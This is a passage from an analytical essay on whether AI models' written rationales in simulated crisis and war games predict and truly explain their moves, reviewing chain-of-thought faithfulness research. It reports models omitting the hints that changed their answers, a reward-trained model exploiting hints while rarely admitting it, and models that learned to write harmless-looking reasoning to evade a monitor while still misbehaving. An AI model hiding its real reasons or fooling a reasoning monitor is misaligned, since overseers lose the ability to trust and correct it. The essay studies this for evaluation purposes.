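| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The leading models did clearly better than chance in round 1, but none did in round 2. Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation and lowest in the Arctic one.

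Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the students learned and discussed the results of round 1 before choosing again, while the models planned round 2 without knowing those results. The prompt had each model write both rounds for every country in one answer.

All six models chose more severe actions in round 2, but "severe" does not always mean hostile. In the Taiwan simulation, the most severe diplomatic option for the United States is to lift all trade restrictions on China. An analyst who used severity to measure aggression would count that concession as an escalation.

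The researchers then had GPT-4o label the reasoning in each explanation. Strategic stability and de-escalation was the main theme in 34 to 38 per cent of explanations, followed by economic interests (17 to 21 per cent) and cooperation with allies and institutions (12 to 16 per cent). The researchers conclude that every model's explanations were mostly cooperative and contained little adversarial reasoning.

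The labels don't sufficiently support that conclusion. The definition of the most common theme includes deterrence and the balance of power as well as restraint, and the researchers classify both that theme and economic interests as strategic rather than cooperative. Together, these two themes account for more than half of the main-theme labels. The researchers also didn't label the students' explanations, so the models may have sounded no more cooperative than people do in the same exercise.

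Still, if models describe almost everything they do as cooperation, I-1 will be a poor predictor. Suppose 85 per cent of a model's self verbs are friendly when it chooses a phone call and 82.5 per cent when it chooses a cyberattack. Its I-1 is then 0.70 before the call and 0.65 before the attack. Detecting that gap reliably would take roughly 3,400 self verbs for each kind of action, even if every verb were an independent observation.

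Single explanations are short, averaging 20 to 25 words for Gemini and Mistral and about 100 for Claude. If an explanation has five self verbs, changing one from friendly to hostile moves I-1 by 0.4, eight times the difference the analyst is looking for.

Comparing a model's score with its own average could help predict its actions. If a model nearly always scores around 0.70, a drop to 0.20 over a long passage is unusual and might precede an unusual action. P-1 might also vary more, because a model can describe its own side as cooperative in every crisis and still describe some rivals as much more hostile than others.

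These explanations can't settle whether stated rationales predict the actions chosen, because the prompt asked for the action's title first and the explanation afterwards. Longer or more polished explanations wouldn't necessarily help either. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that rewriting explanations in more fluent language did not reliably make a model's behaviour easier to predict, and that the information in them mattered more.

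### From reasoning to conclusion to action

A rationale can fail to predict an action because the model doesn't act on its decision, or because its decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these failures by having models play poker, where software can estimate the chance of winning a hand and work out a reasonable move.

The models' actions almost always matched their stated decisions. When the models wrote their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang's software looked for the decision in ordinary prose, the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4 per cent for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Gemini, because the software misread sentences such as "I could call here, but raising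 is stronger", in which a model mentions several moves before choosing one.

The same error could easily occur with AI leaders, who often discuss options they later reject. An analyst who treats the last option mentioned in a rationale as the stated choice may report a large gap between rationales and actions that doesn't exist.

To test the reasoning itself, Wang had the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance at which calling would break even, and a rule to fold if their estimate was below the break-even point, raise if it was more than 0.05 above it, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the break-even point at 0.167 and restated the rule correctly. It then called, citing its hand's "marginal strength", although the rule required it to raise.

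This kind of mistake made up 33 per cent of Haiku's classifiable errors and 8 per cent of DeepSeek's. Of Haiku's mistakes of this kind, 99.5 per cent were on the cautious side. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, they fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of all decisions.

Belief scores describe the early part of this chain, where the poker models were least reliable. The final statement of a decision predicts the action almost perfectly, but an analyst has to remove it because it reveals the choice. A consistent bias is still easier to correct than random error. If a model regularly acts more cautiously than its reasoning implies, a forecaster can learn the difference from earlier games and adjust for it. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games looks similar, but the poker results alone can't show that the cause is the same.

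Some gaps between words and actions come from the simulation software. In Magistrali and Shani's *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), where model agents handled security alerts, 27.2 per cent of actions contradicted the accompanying argument when agents could see one another's rationales. This happened partly because the software calculated the probability of each action and used those probabilities to draw one, separately from the written answer. When the model was close to evenly split between actions, the draw often contradicted the text.

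### Running the test on Payne's games

Payne's data are suitable for a first test of added prediction, provided the analyst uses the actions the models chose and not the ones that accidents produced. The analyst would build up the forecast in stages, checking the log score on held-back games each time:

1. Start with the model, the scenario, the turns remaining, the territory and both sides' previous moves.
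2. Add the model's forecast of its rival's move.
3. Add a simple count of hostile words in the masked reflection.
4. Add the operational code and LTA scores from the same text.

The scores are useful only if the last stage improves on the one before it. As a further check, researchers can have a different model write a reflection on the same turn and score that instead. If this reflection predicts the move equally well, the player's own reflection was only a summary of the situation.

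The tournament is probably too small for a firm answer. Choices within a game depend on one another, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of games, 21, than to the number of choices. Suppose the belief scores improved accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points per game, with a standard deviation of 10 points across games. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −1.6 to 7.6 points, which includes zero. With 100 games and the same average and standard deviation, it would run from about 1 to 5 points.

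## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even if belief scores improved forecasts of an AI leader's moves, the reasons it wrote might not be the ones that produced those moves. Its rationales would then be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors relate, but not to list every calculation.

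Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When they asked the model for its method, its output described adding digit by digit and carrying. That explanation is plausible because people add this way, and a reader who followed it would correctly predict the model's answer, 95. But it is unfaithful because it leaves out the lookup table.

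### Predictive reasons can be unfaithful

Suppose an AI leader plays only games with a deadline, and in every one it cites its credibility and escalates. An analyst who notices this pattern will predict every move in those games. But if the deadline causes the escalation, the leader will stop escalating in a game without a deadline, even though it will still cite its credibility.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
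| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | A leader writes that it is matching its rival's mobilisation. It does so every time, and holds back when researchers take the mobilisation out of the scenario. | A leader cites credibility and escalates, but the deadline produces the escalation. |
| Not predictive | A leader writes that a blockade and talks look equally good. The model does give them equal probability, and a random draw settles it. | A leader writes about sparing civilians, but picks whichever option the menu lists first, in an order that the analyst can't see. |

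The leader's stated concern for credibility can be used to forecast its behavior as long as every game has a deadline. But it would mislead anyone trying to calm the leader down, because reassuring it about its credibility would do nothing.

### Adding a hidden influence

The best-known test of faithfulness adds an influence to the prompt and checks whether the model admits to it.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
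2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a note that an expert prefers C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations mention the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models a subtle hint by reordering the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

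Chen and colleagues tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). These reasoning models are trained to think at length, in a separate text, before answering. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

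Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates aren't inevitable. A model's family and training mattered more than its size. But small gaps between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same explanations gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

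How often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer also depends on the kind of hint. In Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one kind in 59 per cent of the answers it had switched and another kind in none. A single faithfulness rate for a model can therefore mislead, just as a single hostility score can.

Young's most worrying result for leader profiles is that a keyword search found acknowledgements of influence in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. In either case, the lower figure may be the better guide to Payne's reflections and rationales, because the models wrote them as answers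 to a form.

An analyst could run this test on an AI leader by using the deadline as the hint, then counting how many rationales mention time on the turns where adding a deadline changes the move. On turn 19 of the Regime Survival game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "endgame logic dominates", so if the deadline drove that choice, its rationale included the real reason. Payne's data can show how often such phrases occur, but not which moves the deadline changed.

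*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They add that a high score does not guarantee faithful reasoning, because a model that admits to the planted hint may leave out other influences that the test does not measure.

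### Deleting and editing the reasoning

Another approach is to alter a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a large Anthropic model that reasoned step by step through multiple-choice questions. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer. In another, they inserted a mistake, let the model continue from there, and checked whether it reached a different answer.

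The table gives results for four of their eight tasks. The last two columns show roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
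| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model almost always gave the same answers to easy science questions, regardless of changes to its written reasoning. But its answers to algebra questions, which it did badly on without written reasoning, depended heavily on that reasoning.

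This supports the main reply to pessimists, that written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that reached the same conclusion. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The logic questions are a partial exception, since reasoning hardly improved accuracy on them but still affected many answers.

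Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' stated reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that such measures may partly reflect accuracy. A model that can answer correctly without its written reasoning is likely to give the same answer when that reasoning is deleted.

Choosing a move in a crisis may be more like answering an easy science question than doing algebra, since a model can pick an option from Payne's menu without writing anything first. Keeping track of a rival's deceptions over 20 turns may be harder. Researchers could test whether the model needs its written reflection by deleting it and rerunning the decision step. If the model makes the same choices, it didn't need the reflection.

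Even then, the reflection might have contributed. Barez and colleagues note that models often have several routes to the same answer, so a model can still reach it when researchers block one route. Editing the reasoning can also change the answer simply because the edited text is so unlike anything the model would write.

### Changing one fact at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time, citing age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 still preferred the woman 70 per cent of the time, although she now had the other candidate's age and skills.

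Matton and colleagues turned this idea into a general measure. For each fact in a question, they calculate two numbers. One is the fact's effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when another model rewrites the question with that fact changed or removed. If *p* is the original probability of each answer and *q* is the new one, the shift is

Σ *q* ln(*q* / *p*)

The other number is the share of the model's explanations that cite the fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the facts, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the facts that matter.

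Suppose an AI leader launches a nuclear strike 70 per cent of the time in a crisis where it faces a deadline, is losing territory and has its credibility at stake. The rate falls to 10 per cent without the deadline, 50 per cent without the loss of territory, and 65 per cent without the threat to its credibility. The effect of the deadline is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) = 0.79.

| Fact | Effect on the choice | Share of explanations citing it |
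| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | 0.79 | 10% |
| Loss of territory | 0.09 | 60% |
| Threat to credibility | 0.01 | 100% |

The correlation is −0.93, so this leader's explanations tend to put the most emphasis on the facts that least affected its decisions. Three facts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions.

On questions designed to expose social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With only 30 questions of each type, the margins of error are too wide to rank these models, all of which are now old. In one medical case, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

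The GPT models' stated reasons also seemed to omit the influence of safety training. When asked whether a rich man or a poor man was incompetent, the models declined to choose and cited a lack of evidence. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, both models often chose one of the men on the same evidence. An AI leader could similarly avoid using nuclear weapons because of its safety training but give strategic stability as its reason. Its I-1 score would then seem to reflect a theory of politics when it came from a rule about what to avoid.

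### What probes found in strategic games

All these tests look only at the model's inputs and outputs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes to look inside three models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to read a fact, such as an opponent's hidden card, from the numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt. If the probe also works on games it wasn't trained on, those numbers contain the information, although the language model may not use it.

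The models played a repeated game with two possible actions, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player hides their identity. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to recover what they call the models' "internal beliefs" and compared these with what the models said when asked. The internal beliefs were more accurate in four of five tasks. In the fifth, guessing a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the model's activity. A model could therefore have a better estimate of its rival than the one it states.

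But the models made poor use of their internal beliefs. In the two-action game, Sobotka and colleagues worked out the best move given the model's internal belief about its opponent. That move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. The models made similarly poor use of the beliefs they stated.

The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to push them towards a different belief. In the two-action game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In poker, it moved gpt-oss's choices in the expected direction only slightly more often than chance. This could mean that beliefs have little influence on action, or that the probe had found only part of what the model uses. The payoff result doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

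These findings don't transfer directly to AI leaders, because the three models had to reply with only a move, without writing out their reasoning. When Sobotka and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 space to reason first, their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every task. GPT-5.4 mini, which had no such space, showed only a small gap between belief and action in the two-action game, where acting on its stated beliefs would have earned it more in just 8.5 per cent of games. That figure rose to 28.1 per cent with a third action, and Payne's menu has 30 actions.

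When the researchers wrote a model's internal belief into its prompt, its choices changed considerably, though it didn't consistently earn more. This is encouraging for profilers, because a written belief may influence a model's move even when the same belief, left unwritten, has little effect.

### Rewriting a leader's view of its rival

Payne's games are well suited to testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones, because each model receives its own reflection word for word before it decides. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the written reasoning, to the answer. It warns that reasoning can correlate strongly with an answer that the model drew directly from the prompt. An experiment can separate the two routes by changing the reflection while keeping the facts the same.

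1. Take saved turns from many games and remove any announced plan from the reflections.
2. Rewrite only the model's interpretation of its rival. For example, "Beta is exploiting our restraint" becomes "Beta is protecting its border". Past attacks, lost territory and the deadline stay as they were.
3. Write a control version that rewords the same passages but keeps them hostile.
4. Give each version to the model that wrote the original, have it make a new forecast and decision many times, and count the nuclear moves it chooses, ignoring accidents.
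5. In a separate version, keep the hostile reflection and make the rival's recorded behaviour friendlier.

The researcher can't make every hostile verb cooperative, because some may describe things the rival really did. The invented president from the border crisis used 9 cooperative and 21 hostile verbs for others, which gives a P-1 of −0.40. If 12 of the hostile verbs describe real actions, the researcher can change only the other 9. The result is 18 cooperative and 12 hostile verbs, which raises P-1 to 0.20.

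| Result | What it would imply for P-1 |
| --- | --- |
| The friendly rewrite reduces nuclear moves and the control doesn't | The written view of the rival helps to produce the move, so P-1 measures something the model uses. |
| The friendly rewrite changes nothing, but friendlier facts reduce nuclear moves | The model responds to the facts directly, and P-1 is at best a summary of them. |
| Neither the rewrite nor the facts change anything | Something else, such as the deadline, drives the move. P-1 doesn't explain it. |
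| The friendly rewrite increases nuclear moves | The view matters, but the model takes advantage of a rival it describes as harmless. A high P-1 would be a warning sign. |
| The control changes the moves as much as the friendly rewrite | Rewording alone disturbs the model, so the experiment can't test P-1. |

The size of the effect also matters. Suppose the model chooses nuclear moves 60 per cent of the time with its original reflection, 50 per cent with the friendly one and 20 per cent with friendlier facts. Changing the facts then has four times the effect of changing the reflection. With 200 independent decisions per version, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a real study would need more decisions.

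An edited reflection that is friendly to the rival might also have no effect on the model's decision because it contradicts the record of attacks. Researchers can avoid this by running the reflection step many times on the same prompt instead of editing the result, since some reflections will be friendlier than others by chance. The decision step receives the same facts each time, so if milder moves follow friendlier reflections, the text of the reflections must be responsible. But the reflections will also differ in other ways, so the analyst won't know whether the view of the rival or something else in the text changed the moves.

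The same method could test whether the character in the leader brief affects a model's moves as well as its prose. Wang conjectures that actions may drift towards a cautious default whatever the character. In the poker games, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the reference move 55.5 per cent of the time when told to play in a tight, aggressive style and 53.1 per cent when given no style, although that is a crude measure of character. A more direct test would be to delete "my cunning and pragmatic nature" from a reflection and rerun the decision.

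A clear success would show that the model uses its written view of the rival, but it wouldn't prove that the original reflection was faithful, because the deadline could matter more without the reflection mentioning it.

### Whether the scores describe beliefs

A profile can still be useful when an agent's stated reasons are not its real ones. It can help predict the agent's moves as long as they are reliably linked to its words, whatever causes the link. It can also be used to compare models, if the claim is about how they write. For example, one model might describe rivals as hostile twice as often as another in the same crises, and that difference could affect the officials who read its advice.

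If the stated reasons aren't the real ones, acting on the profile is dangerous. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models when a monitor found misbehaviour in their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning but continued to misbehave. Likewise, training an AI leader to raise its P-1 score might make its language friendlier without reducing the number of nuclear strikes it launches.

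Barez and colleagues give two reasons to demand faithfulness from models even though people also rationalise: investigators can check what people say against other evidence, and researchers can inspect a model's internal activity, which they can't ethically do to a person. Scholars have made the first kind of check on human leaders, testing their sincerity against private recordings. An AI leader's private reflection is a weaker check, because it is another text from the same model.

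Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean an estimate of something with a right answer, such as an opponent's card, and say explicitly that they don't mean belief as philosophers and cognitive scientists understand it. P-1 has no such right answer, since no fact settles whether political life is friendly. A researcher could get closer by scripting some rivals to be hostile and others peaceful, training a probe to tell them apart, and comparing the probe's readings with P-1. This would require open weights, which rules out the three models in Payne's tournament, and it would test only the model's view of one rival.

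For now, the scores support claims only about the beliefs a model expresses. If rewriting the reflection changed a model's moves across many crises, it would be reasonable to say that the model acts on a hostile view of its rival. Without that evidence, a P-1 of −0.40 shows only that the model describes others as hostile.
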